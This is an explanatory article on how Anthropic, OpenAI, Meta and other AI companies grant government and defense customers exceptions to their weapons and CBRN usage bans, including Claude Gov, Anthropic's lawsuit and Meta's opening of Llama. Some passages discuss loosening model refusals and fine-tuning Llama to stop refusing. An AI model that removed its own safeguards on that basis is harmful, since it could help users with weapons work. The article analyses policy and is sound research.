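# Government and defense exceptions to AI companies' bans on weapons use

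## What is a government exception to an AI usage policy?

A government exception is a contract term that lets a particular government customer, or a class of them, use an AI model in ways its maker forbids for everyone else. The companies behind the best-known AI models publish usage rules, most of which forbid developing weapons. Since 2024, five of these companies have offered different terms to military, intelligence and other public agencies, mainly in the United States: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok), which now issues its policies under the name SpaceXSI. The early exceptions were narrow permissions for tasks such as intelligence analysis, but most new terms in 2026 allowed any lawful use. This change matters most for the companies' bans on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a model's help with these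 could do the most damage.

### Usage policies and whom they bind

A usage policy is a company's published list of rules for its customers. Meta and SpaceXSI call theirs an acceptable use policy. Customers accept the policy together with the terms of service or the license, which makes it part of a contract. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and often names uses outside its purpose. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts. Using a model outside the scope of its model card is therefore less serious than using it in a way the policy prohibits.

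Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's product. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. By default, the same rules apply to government agencies and private firms. Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through Carahsoft, a reseller to US public agencies, require them and their users to comply with the Usage Policy.

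Because the rules rest on a contract, another contract can change them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. The same clause already appeared in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), the version of June 6, 2024.

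The clause's wording allows Anthropic to tailor any of its prohibitions, even the CBRN rules in its "Universal Usage Standards", which apply to all users and all uses. The clause also does not require Anthropic to publish what it agrees with a customer, so outsiders learn of an exception when one of the parties announces it, or when a lawsuit or records request reveals the text.

### What the public policies forbid

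An exception makes sense only against the rule it departs from, and the five companies' rules on weapons differ a good deal in detail.

Anthropic's weapons ban is the longest. It forbids customers to design, synthesize, produce, acquire, operate, test or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to plan their deployment. It also covers precursors, delivery mechanisms and "weapons-critical technology" such as uranium enrichment or the design of a nuclear device. A separate line forbids altering biological or chemical agents to change properties such as lethality, transmissibility or resistance to medical countermeasures. The ban also covers conventional weapons, including software for targeting and fire control.

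Much of this detail is recent. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a general ban on weapons and "dangerous materials" but did not name CBRN weapons. By April 2026, the policy forbade customers to synthesize or otherwise develop CBRN weapons, according to a copy held by ConductAtlas, an outside archive of company terms (*Anthropic Usage Policy*, 2026). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the current text on October 8, presents most of the changes as clarifications and cites new patterns of misuse, including weapons development.

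OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). A separate line forbids use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without OpenAI's review and approval. An agency that wants help with weapons work therefore faces both restrictions, the first because of the subject and the second because of who is asking. The October 2025 version of the second line covered national security and intelligence but not law enforcement.

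The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), effective August 14, 2026, forbids customers to "develop bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". The policy does not define the last phrase, but it presumably covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The policy does not mention conventional weapons, although a broader rule forbids critically harming human life.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, does not mention weapons. A ban on CBRN work has to come from its general rules against facilitating violence, terrorism and illegal activity. The rule on illegal activity lists, as an example, instructions for synthesizing illegal or regulated substances. These rules may restrict a private customer about as much as an express ban would, but they may restrict a government less, since a state's own weapons program can be lawful under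 that state's law, and the rule against illegal activity would then not apply. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

Meta wrote its rules for Llama around whole fields of activity. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities that risk death or bodily harm, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to the US export regulations for arms. It lists guns and illegal weapons separately. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* adds materials and activities subject to two US statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. This is the most restrictive of the five baselines for a defense ministry, so Meta needed an exception even for military work unrelated to CBRN weapons.

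### Four ways to write an exception

In the narrowest form of exception, the company lists the tasks an agency may carry out and leaves every other prohibition in place. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions took this form. They allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, while the ban on designing or using weapons remained.

A company can instead waive some of its rules for a class of customers, without examining each task. Meta did this in November 2024, when it let US defense and national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

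With case-by-case approval, the company decides on each exception separately. OpenAI's public policy, under the heading "OpenAI-approved use", allows exceptions for specific partners after a review of the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each approval applies only to that partner and that use, under the conditions attached.

The broadest form of exception is the any-lawful-use clause, which permits any legal use, usually with a few exclusions. In its 2026 agreement with the US Department of Defense, OpenAI accepted use "for all lawful purposes" and added limits on autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's public policy describes case-by-case approval instead, so a company's public policy does not reliably show what form a particular contract takes.

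A hypothetical request shows how much the forms of exception differ. An intelligence analyst gives a model forty reports on a foreign state's suspected chemical weapons program and asks for a summary of the sites and people involved and the program's progress. The reports mention a production step that keeps failing. To estimate how soon the program's engineers could succeed, the analyst then asks how they might get that step to work. The summary is ordinary intelligence work, but an answer to the second question would be equally useful to someone who wanted to make the weapon.

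| Form of exception | May the analyst have the summary? | May the analyst have the answer on the failing step? |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | Yes, if the list includes foreign intelligence analysis | Probably not, if the weapons ban remains in force beside the list |
| Waiver for a class of customers | Yes, if the agency belongs to the class and the waiver lifts the ban on intelligence work | Only if the waiver lifts the weapons ban as well |
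| Case-by-case approval | Yes, if the company approved this agency for this kind of analysis | Not unless the approval extends to technical weapons questions |
| Any-lawful-use clause | Yes, with no decision by the company | Yes, unless a law or one of the exclusions forbids it |

The forms of exception differ most in how they treat uses that nobody anticipated when the contract was written. If the contract lists permitted uses, an agency must ask the company for permission to do anything new. An any-lawful-use clause instead allows any legal use except those the company foresaw and had the bargaining power to prohibit in the contract.

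Omissions from a government agreement are important but hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in the Pentagon agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. CBRN weapons are not on that list, or among the uses ruled out in the national security principles that OpenAI published at the same time, in July 2026. This does not show that OpenAI has agreed to help with such weapons, because the ban in its public policy may still apply to the Pentagon, or the company may have thought the law sufficient. Which explanation is right depends on the rest of the contract, particularly on whether the public policy is binding wherever the contract does not say otherwise.

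### How a model reaches a government user

The terms an analyst works under also depend on how the agency obtained the model. Under a direct contract, the agency and the AI company negotiate the terms, and both sign the document that contains any exception. Sales through a government cloud service can work in much the same way. When Anthropic made two Claude 3 models available in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community and in Amazon's GovCloud service, it also adapted its own service agreements for government customers.

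When an agency uses an AI model through a contractor's platform, the contractor stands between the agency and the model's maker. Palantir, a US company whose data-analysis software many defense and intelligence agencies use, builds other companies' models into its products. The agency has a contract with Palantir, and Palantir has one with the model's maker, so a restriction binds the agency by contract only if Palantir's terms include it. Anthropic's policy covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, but an agency that has signed nothing with Anthropic may not consider itself bound. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but using the models to power an application's own features does not by itself require that approval.

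The remaining route is to download the model. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run it on their own machines. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* still incorporates the acceptable use policy by reference, but once an agency runs Llama on a closed network, Meta has no account to suspend and no record of what anyone asked. Some downloadable models have even fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that itself contains no list of forbidden uses, so the license has no ban that would require a government exception.

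### Promises and software

The limits described so far are contractual promises about use. They restrain a customer only as far as the customer keeps them, or someone else can notice a breach and respond. Technical safeguards act directly on the model's output. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and flag or block those on a forbidden subject. OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction between "policy-level restrictions" on commercial users and "model-level safeguards" in a statement that Amnesty International published.

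For ordinary customers, the policy's rules and the model's behavior largely match, because developers train their models with the policy in mind. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study published some months after the Stanford text of the same title, notes that many developers give this as a purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model. The risks Meta tried to reduce this way in Llama 2 correspond to the prohibitions in that model's license.

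A government exception changes what a customer is permitted to do, but signing a contract does not retrain the model. An analyst with full permission may still get a refusal, because the model responds to questions about chemical weapons as it would for anyone else. To make the permission usable, the company has to loosen the safeguards too. Anthropic has done so with Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security customers that refuse less than its commercial ones. Some private customers can also apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and its Life Sciences Verification Program.

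A contract can also forbid something that the model will readily do. In defending its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI argued that other AI labs, which are its competitors, had reduced or removed their safety guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. In its own principles, OpenAI provides for audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them, but accepts that it may have a limited view of what its customer is doing in highly sensitive settings. When safeguards are loosened and the company does no monitoring, the wording of the contract is the main remaining limit on how the customer uses the model.

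## What did Anthropic permit government agencies, and what did it keep forbidden?

Anthropic's terms for US agencies at first permitted one task, analyzing foreign intelligence. By January 2026 they also allowed offensive cyber operations. Most of what outsiders know about these terms comes from the company's announcements, an unnamed source in the press, and the papers in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon and other agencies in March 2026. These sources give some detail on the new permissions but much less on the remaining prohibitions, including the weapons ban.

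### The exceptions of June 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic announced its first government exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use its models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them. The announcement did not name the agencies or give the criteria for choosing them.

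Without an exception, much of this work would have broken the general policy. The version that took effect on June 6, 2024 prohibited customers from targeting or tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and listed facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. An analyst who follows a sabotage network through its members' messages is tracking people without their consent, even if the agency has legal authority to do so.

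All other restrictions stayed in force, including the four that Anthropic named in its announcement: the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. Neither the announcement nor the policy named CBRN weapons, but the policy's general weapons clause covered any system designed to cause harm or loss of life. That clearly includes chemical and nuclear weapons, so the exception did not permit any agency to design them.

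Anthropic told agencies in its announcement that the ban on the "use" of weapons remained, but the weapons clause in the June 2024 policy prohibited only producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them. Other rules covered most of what this clause left out, in particular a ban on facilitating any act of violence against individuals or groups. Still, the announcement was clearer than the policy about whether an agency could use Claude while operating a weapon.

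Anthropic also described the exceptions in its online help center. It wrote that it "may allow" foreign intelligence analysis for selected government entities, and it repeated the list of remaining bans and added domestic surveillance to it. Under these terms, an agency with the intelligence exception was still bound by the weapons ban. But Anthropic introduced that exception with the words "for example", which left open whether it had granted other exceptions to other agencies.

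### Palantir and Claude Gov

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, credits such partnerships with getting Claude onto classified systems at the Pentagon and other agencies. It lists mostly large-scale office work, such as processing complex data, identifying trends and reviewing documents, along with helping officials who must make decisions quickly.

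Because the partnership included defense agencies, it was unclear whether the June terms still applied. An Anthropic employee wrote in a public online discussion that they had checked internally and that the partnership was subject to the same terms. If so, the ban on designing or using weapons applied to everyone who used Claude through Palantir. To support this, the employee quoted the June announcement and the help-center page but not the agreement with Palantir, so the statement is good evidence of how Anthropic's staff understood the terms but weaker evidence of what the agreement contained.

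The next change was to the model itself. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of the lawsuit in Anthropic's favor that August. Anthropic did not announce the models publicly until June 2025.

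Anthropic built Claude Gov using feedback from national security agencies, which wanted a model that handled classified information better, worked in more of the languages they needed and could analyze cybersecurity data in more depth. Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than its commercial models in areas such as handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. "Military operations" is broad enough to include some questions about weapons, but weapons design is not among the examples.

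The contract terms changed separately, through an addendum to the Usage Policy for government customers. According to the complaint, the addendum permits Claude to analyze "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information", which the ordinary policy would forbid. The June 2024 exception was similar, but it required the analysis to be legally authorized, while the addendum, as Anthropic describes it, requires the information to have been lawfully collected. The complaint gives this permission only as an example, so the addendum may well contain others.

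Agencies that bought ordinary Claude through Carahsoft remained under the general Usage Policy, but more of the government became able to obtain Claude Gov. In August 2025, according to the court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to the executive, legislative and judicial branches. Anthropic had designed the Claude Gov models for national security work, which most offices in those branches don't do.

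### From analysis to cyber operations

Axios' *Scoop*, from October 2025, describes four more changes Anthropic was planning. Axios learned of them from one source familiar with the matter, and an Anthropic spokesperson did not respond to its request for comment.

The largest change was to cyber operations. Agencies had been using Claude for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats, and the plan would let customers like the Pentagon conduct operations with Claude Gov, as long as a human stayed in the loop. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it. Agencies could have it write material for military purposes, such as war-gaming scenarios and training documents. Anthropic would also offer sandboxes, or isolated test environments, where customers could explore possible future uses. It had previously restricted that kind of exploration.

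By January 2026 at least part of this plan was in effect. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that the usage policy for Pentagon work then had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", among other activities. It was the Pentagon's platform partners, the companies through which it accessed Claude, that had agreed to this policy.

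Offensive cyber operations are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2024 terms, which kept the ban on "malicious" cyber operations. The underlying policy also forbade customers to gain unauthorized access to computer systems or to violate their security and integrity. An attack on a foreign network does both, even if a lawful operation by the US military is arguably not malicious. The Pentagon's terms must therefore have lifted a prohibition that Anthropic had told the public would remain. The court's summary does not mention the condition that a human stay in the loop, so it is unclear whether the contract included that part of the plan.

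By 2026 agencies could also use Claude to help collect some intelligence, whereas in 2024 they could only give it material they already had. The court did not specify what kinds of collection the policy allowed or whether the targets had to be foreign.

The court's list was also incomplete, as the word "including" implies. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February 26 statement that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Claude for modeling and simulation and operational planning, as well as for intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Simulation is consistent with the war-gaming that Axios had reported was planned. Operational planning is close to battlefield management, which Anthropic's public policies have forbidden by name since 2023.

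### What happened to the weapons ban

The public accounts of these terms become less informative about weapons as the permissions grow.

| Terms | Ban on designing weapons | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions for selected agencies, June 2024 | Expressly kept | Not named, but covered by the general wording |
| Palantir partnership, November 2024 | Unchanged, according to an Anthropic employee | Not named |
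| Claude Gov and the government addendum, 2025 | Not mentioned in Anthropic's description of either | Not mentioned |
| Changes planned in October 2025 | Not among the four changes | Not mentioned |
| Policy for Pentagon work, January 2026 | Not mentioned in the court's summary | Not mentioned |

During the same period, Anthropic made the ban for ordinary customers more explicit. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* compares the old and new weapons clauses and shows that the policy that took effect on September 15, 2025 was the first update to name CBRN weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the new version, *Usage policy update* (2025), discusses cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and consumer protection, but does not mention the change to the weapons clause.

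Whether the new CBRN wording also applied to the Pentagon depends on how Anthropic drafted the government terms, which its complaint and the court describe differently. The complaint refers to an addendum to the Usage Policy. An addendum normally changes only the items it mentions, so the CBRN ban would apply to the Pentagon unless the addendum lifted it. The court refers to a usage policy specific to the Pentagon. If that is a complete document that replaces the public policy, a CBRN ban applies only if the document includes one. The two descriptions may refer to the same text, since a lawyer could call a long addendum a policy of its own.

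Other evidence suggests that the general weapons ban no longer fully applied. The complaint cites an NBC News report of February 25, 2026. According to its headline, Anthropic says the US military can use the company's systems for missile defense. Missile defense involves operating weapons. If that permission was already in force, the 2024 ban on the "design or use" of weapons no longer covered every use.

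The ban on designing weapons may have lasted longer. None of the known permissions covers design; they all concern intelligence, cyber operations, planning or writing documents. The negotiations that began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses, also provide indirect evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic must therefore still have had a good many restrictions at the time, and a ban on designing weapons, including CBRN weapons, was probably one of them.

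The same finding shows how little Anthropic relied on that ban as a contract term, since it was prepared to accept the new agreement without a separate CBRN clause. In a statement published during the dispute, Anthropic described fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance as its only concerns. The company may have believed that the law already ruled out the worst CBRN uses, or that the Pentagon would never ask a commercial model for such help.

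### The limit to Level 2 models

In June 2024 Anthropic's exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2. The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. They are loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A Level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities. It may, for instance, produce some information about biological weapons, but the information is too unreliable to be of much use or is no better than what a search engine would find. Level 3 is for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

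The condition therefore protected against CBRN misuse even if an agency or a rogue employee broke the weapons ban without Anthropic knowing. As long as the agency had only a Level 2 model, the model's answers would have contributed little to a weapons program.

Anthropic's commercial models soon moved past that level. In May 2025 the company introduced Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 to reduce the risk that the model could help someone develop CBRN weapons (brainai-pro.pages.dev, *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance*, 2025). The protections were meant to make the model harder to trick into ignoring its rules. According to Tech Edition, they were also meant to block attempts to use it to design or make such weapons.

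This meant Anthropic had to keep its government customers on Level 2 models while private customers moved on to better ones, extend the exceptions to Level 3 models, or drop the condition. The first version of Claude Gov doesn't show which it chose, because the Pentagon was using it two months before Opus 4 appeared. For later versions, Anthropic told the court that Claude Gov models undergo "rigorous safety testing" but did not give a level.

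The original limit is probably no longer in force. By the time of the court's order in August 2026, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, then a new model, in a range of sensitive contexts. Anthropic had also called the limit temporary from the start. Even so, this was the public commitment most directly connected to the danger of CBRN weapons, and the company appears to have let it lapse without a public replacement.

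How much the change matters depends on which safeguards came with the newer models. A classified network already provides some of the protection Level 3 is meant to provide, because models on it are hard to steal and only vetted people can use them, but it does not block dangerous answers. The court found that commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, while the monitoring on Claude Gov cannot. If a recent Claude Gov model has as much information about pathogens as the commercial models that needed Level 3 protections, only its training and the contract remain to keep it from giving that information to a cleared user.

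### Did the policy always ban autonomous warfare and mass surveillance?

Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and on the surveillance of Americans en masse. Its complaint says the Usage Policy had always prohibited both "by its terms". The company's earlier policies are public, so readers can compare this claim with their wording.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15 of that year, barred customers from using its services to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", which would include autonomous weapons. It also barred businesses from gathering information on an individual or a group in order to track or target them. The policy does not mention autonomous weapons, human oversight of weapons, mass surveillance or Americans, but these broader bans cover many of the same uses.

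The June 2024 version of the policy gives the claim about weapons less support, because Anthropic had by then removed the word "utilize" from the weapons clause. A customer who built software for an autonomous weapon would still have broken the rule against designing systems to cause harm, and one who ran such software would have broken the rule against facilitating violence. But readers have to infer the prohibition from several clauses, none of which was written with autonomy in mind.

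The older texts' surveillance rules protected everyone, whatever their nationality, so they covered Americans without naming them. But the June 2024 clause concerned targeting or tracking "a person", which describes the surveillance of a suspect better than the analysis of bulk data about millions of people. The current policy closes this gap by extending the ban to "analysis of previously collected data". It also now forbids customers to put weapons on autonomous platforms. But the current policy took effect eight months after the complaint, so it cannot show what the policy had always contained.

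Practice before the dispute supports Anthropic's position better than the wording does, at least on surveillance. The help-center page listed domestic surveillance among the uses still banned for agencies. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* (2025) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that agencies were using Claude for national security while the usage policy restricted domestic surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded, again as undisputed, that the policy for Pentagon work had contained both restrictions "at all times".

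The complaint's statement is therefore roughly right about what the policy prohibited but wrong about its wording, since neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version contains the two bans as Anthropic stated them in court. The version given in court is also narrower. In June 2024, Anthropic told agencies that they could not use Claude to design or use any weapon. The restriction it defended in 2026 applied only to lethal weapons operating without human oversight. That leaves out nearly all CBRN weapons work, such as designing a nerve agent with Claude's help, because such work is not autonomous warfare.

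## How did Meta open Llama to defense users?

Meta's exception covered many more organizations than Anthropic's, but Meta explained it in much less detail. On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies and the private companies supporting them could use Llama for defense and national security work. Five months earlier, Anthropic had told agencies which task it was permitting and which bans remained. Meta specified neither, so whether its ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work still applies to these users depends on how one reads a single item in Llama's use policy.

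### The announcement of November 2024

Clegg's blog post announcing the change, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 companies that would bring Llama to the government but no defense or intelligence agencies. The companies included military contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Anduril, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and the consultancies Deloitte and Accenture Federal Services. Palantir was also on the list, three days before it announced its partnership with Anthropic.

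Some of the uses Clegg described were ordinary office work. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose problems faster. Lockheed Martin was using the model to write code and analyze data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organizations, was doing work closer to combat. It was fine-tuning Llama, or training it further on specialized material, to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg also suggested that language models could track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses.

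None of these uses involves CBRN weapons. But they were examples, and Clegg did not write that agencies had to keep to them.

He mentioned America's "closest allies" but didn't offer them anything specific. According to the Deccan Herald, a Meta spokesperson told the press that the company would share Llama with Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the first public sign that their governments could use it for military work. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

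### Which part of the policy did Meta waive?

Clegg's post does not mention the acceptable use policy. The Deccan Herald called the move an exception to that policy, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had "granted approval" to agencies and contractors. Neither account specifies which terms of the policy stopped applying.

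Meta's Llama 3 policy bans activities that risk death or bodily harm and lists six groups of them. The first group covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to US arms export regulations. The second covers guns and illegal weapons, including their development.

Meta seems to have prohibited all military use, although its policy could be read as banning only dangerous uses, in which case nobody would need an exception to summarize maintenance documents. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* discusses an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's power grid. Operating critical infrastructure is on the same list as military use, and Meta answers that the policy prohibits it, without asking whether it would put anyone at risk. If the same reasoning applies to military use, the policy prohibited even harmless uses.

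The nuclear ban is part of that first group and has no clause of its own, so if Meta waived the whole group for defense users, it waived the nuclear ban too. The ban is very broad, since "nuclear industries or applications" would cover a civilian power plant as well as a warhead.

Starting with Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta put chemical and biological bans in the same group as the phrase about arms exports. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 both have the same first group as the Llama 3 text. The *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 extends the phrase about arms exports to materials and activities subject to the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act or the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, and the Llama 4 policy has the same wording. So when Clegg made his announcement, the policy for Meta's newest model already named both statutes in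 the group of uses that the exception had to change.

Whether the exception reached them depends on how much Meta waived, and there are at least three possibilities.

| What Meta may have waived | Nuclear weapons work | Chemical and biological weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words "military", "warfare" and "espionage" | The policy still forbids it | The policy still forbids it |
| The whole first group | The policy forbids it only if the weapon or activity is illegal | The policy still forbids it as illegal weapons work |
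| The whole policy | Only the license's general duty to obey the law applies | Only the license's general duty to obey the law applies |

The narrowest reading does not fit Clegg's examples very well. Technical documents about military aircraft are often subject to the arms export regulations, so a contractor working with them would probably also need Meta to lift that part of the group. From Llama 3.2 on, the two weapons statutes are in the same phrase as those regulations. The simplest explanation is that Meta waived the whole group. But nothing Clegg described required permission for nuclear, chemical or biological work, and he wrote that countries should use AI for national security in accordance with international law. Meta may not have considered how far its waiver extended.

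Whether Meta waived the first group entirely makes little practical difference for chemical and biological weapons, because the second group still forbids developing illegal weapons and another part of the policy forbids illegal activity in general. It matters more for nuclear weapons because the United States has a lawful nuclear arsenal. A contractor that maintains American warheads is not developing an illegal weapon, so the first group was probably the only part of the policy that stopped it from using Llama for that work.

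### A permission outside the license

Meta did not add the exception to its public policies. The Llama 3 policy on its website in August 2026 still banned military use without exempting anyone. The policy for Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025 after opening Llama to defense users, did the same.

On its FAQ page, Meta tells government agencies and their partners to email the company if they want to do something that the license or the policy prohibits. Meta then considers each request "on a case-by-case basis". This is hard to reconcile with Clegg's announcement, which seemed to give a whole class of users permission at once. The public documents support two readings. The 14 named companies may already have had permission while everyone else had to apply, or the announcement may have covered all US defense work, with the email address meant for doubtful cases.

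The difference could matter a good deal to a contractor. Suppose a small firm that is not on Clegg's list builds a planning tool for the US Army with Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires the firm to follow the use policy, which forbids military use. If the firm breaches any term of the license, Meta can terminate it, and the firm must then stop using the model and delete it. The firm has also agreed to protect Meta against third-party claims over the firm's use of Llama.

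If Meta tried to enforce those terms, the firm could cite the blog post. California law governs the license, and a court there might well be unsympathetic if Meta accused a defense contractor of breach after publicly inviting such firms to use Llama. But the post does not specify which versions of Llama it covers, which prohibitions it lifts or how long the permission lasts. A contractor working for the Canadian military would have a weaker case, since Clegg's post does not mention Canada. A careful firm would ask Meta for written permission before building anything expensive.

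A contractor would also need to ask about a second rule, which Meta added with Llama 3.2. It forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A model that refuses questions about attacks is of limited use to a military planner, so a contractor may want to fine-tune it to stop refusing. That could break the new rule even if Meta had allowed the military use. Scale AI presumably settled the matter with Meta, but Clegg's post does not mention it.

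### What a waiver changes for a downloaded model

A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama without Meta's permission. According to the journalist David Meyer's (2024) summary of the report in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, the researchers turned a year-old, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and helping commanders make operational decisions. Meyer wrote that American contractors were now doing much the same thing with Meta's permission.

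The military threat from ChatBIT is easy to overstate. Reuters reported that it outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but Meyer pointed out that it was unclear what "capable" meant here, or whether anyone was using the tool. The episode is better evidence of the use policy's limits. Meta correctly told Reuters that it had not authorized the Chinese government to use Llama for military purposes, but this made no difference to the researchers, who already had the model.

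Meta says on its FAQ page that it cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users send them to Meta or publish them. By August 2024, people had downloaded Llama more than 350 million times, according to the Deccan Herald. Meta could in theory terminate a Chinese institute's license and demand that it delete the model, but Meta could not check whether the institute had complied.

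Meta's exception changed American agencies' legal position but gave them no new technical ability, since they could already have downloaded Llama and run it on a classified network. The legal change matters to a company like Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers who read licenses and a government customer that expects it to honor them, but it matters very little to anyone prepared to ignore the license.

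Meta's nuclear, chemical and biological bans could also restrain only users who respected its terms, and established American contractors are among the users most likely to do so. If the exception lifted the nuclear ban for these contractors, it exempted the group that the ban affected most.

### The argument over openness

Clegg's main argument was about competition with China. He expected one open standard for AI to spread worldwide, as the Linux and Android operating systems had, and to become part of other countries' technology, manufacturing and finance. China was also trying to supply that standard. If American agencies and their allies adopted Llama, he argued, the United States would be more likely to supply it, and it would reflect democratic values. He added that open-source software had supported American defense research for decades.

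Meta also had a commercial interest in the argument. Its executives worried that governments would regulate open models harshly, and the Reuters report had increased that worry, according to two people the Deccan Herald cited. A model that the US military depended on would be harder to restrict. Meyer doubted that Meta made the announcement in response to Reuters, because it could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a couple of days, but thought fear of this kind of reaction was part of the motive.

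Critics in Congress drew the opposite conclusion. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the Chinese military's use of Llama as a reason for export controls that would keep American AI out of China. One weakness in Clegg's case is that China's military can also build on a model Meta publishes for the whole world to use, and a sentence in the license will not prevent that.

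Meta replied that one outdated version of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast. This argument has become stronger since 2024, as Chinese developers have produced better open-weight models. But it only concerns military advantage. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous even if other models could give the same help.

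Advocates of open-source software had a different complaint. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, did not count Llama as open source, in part because Meta restricts how people may use it, and the military ban was one of those restrictions. A license that met the definition would have let the Pentagon use Llama without an exception, but it would also have let the Chinese military use it.

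### Meta's newer models

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Customers cannot run it on their own machines, and software developers reach it through an online service called the Meta Model API.

ConductAtlas recorded the terms of that service in July and August 2026. They require customers to follow a separate acceptable use policy, but the restrictions apply "unless expressly permitted by Meta". The contract therefore lets Meta exempt a government customer, which the Llama policies did not. The terms also allow Meta to keep customers' prompts and the model's answers as needed to detect violations, an ability it gave up with Llama.

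By contrast, the license for Muse Glimmer, the small open-weight model that Meta released that August, has no list of forbidden uses. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists as out of scope only audio and uses that break the law or the Apache 2.0 license. The card refers developers to a usage policy, but only in its advice on responsible use, so the policy may not bind someone who merely downloads the model. A defense contractor can run Muse Glimmer on a single offline computer without asking Meta.

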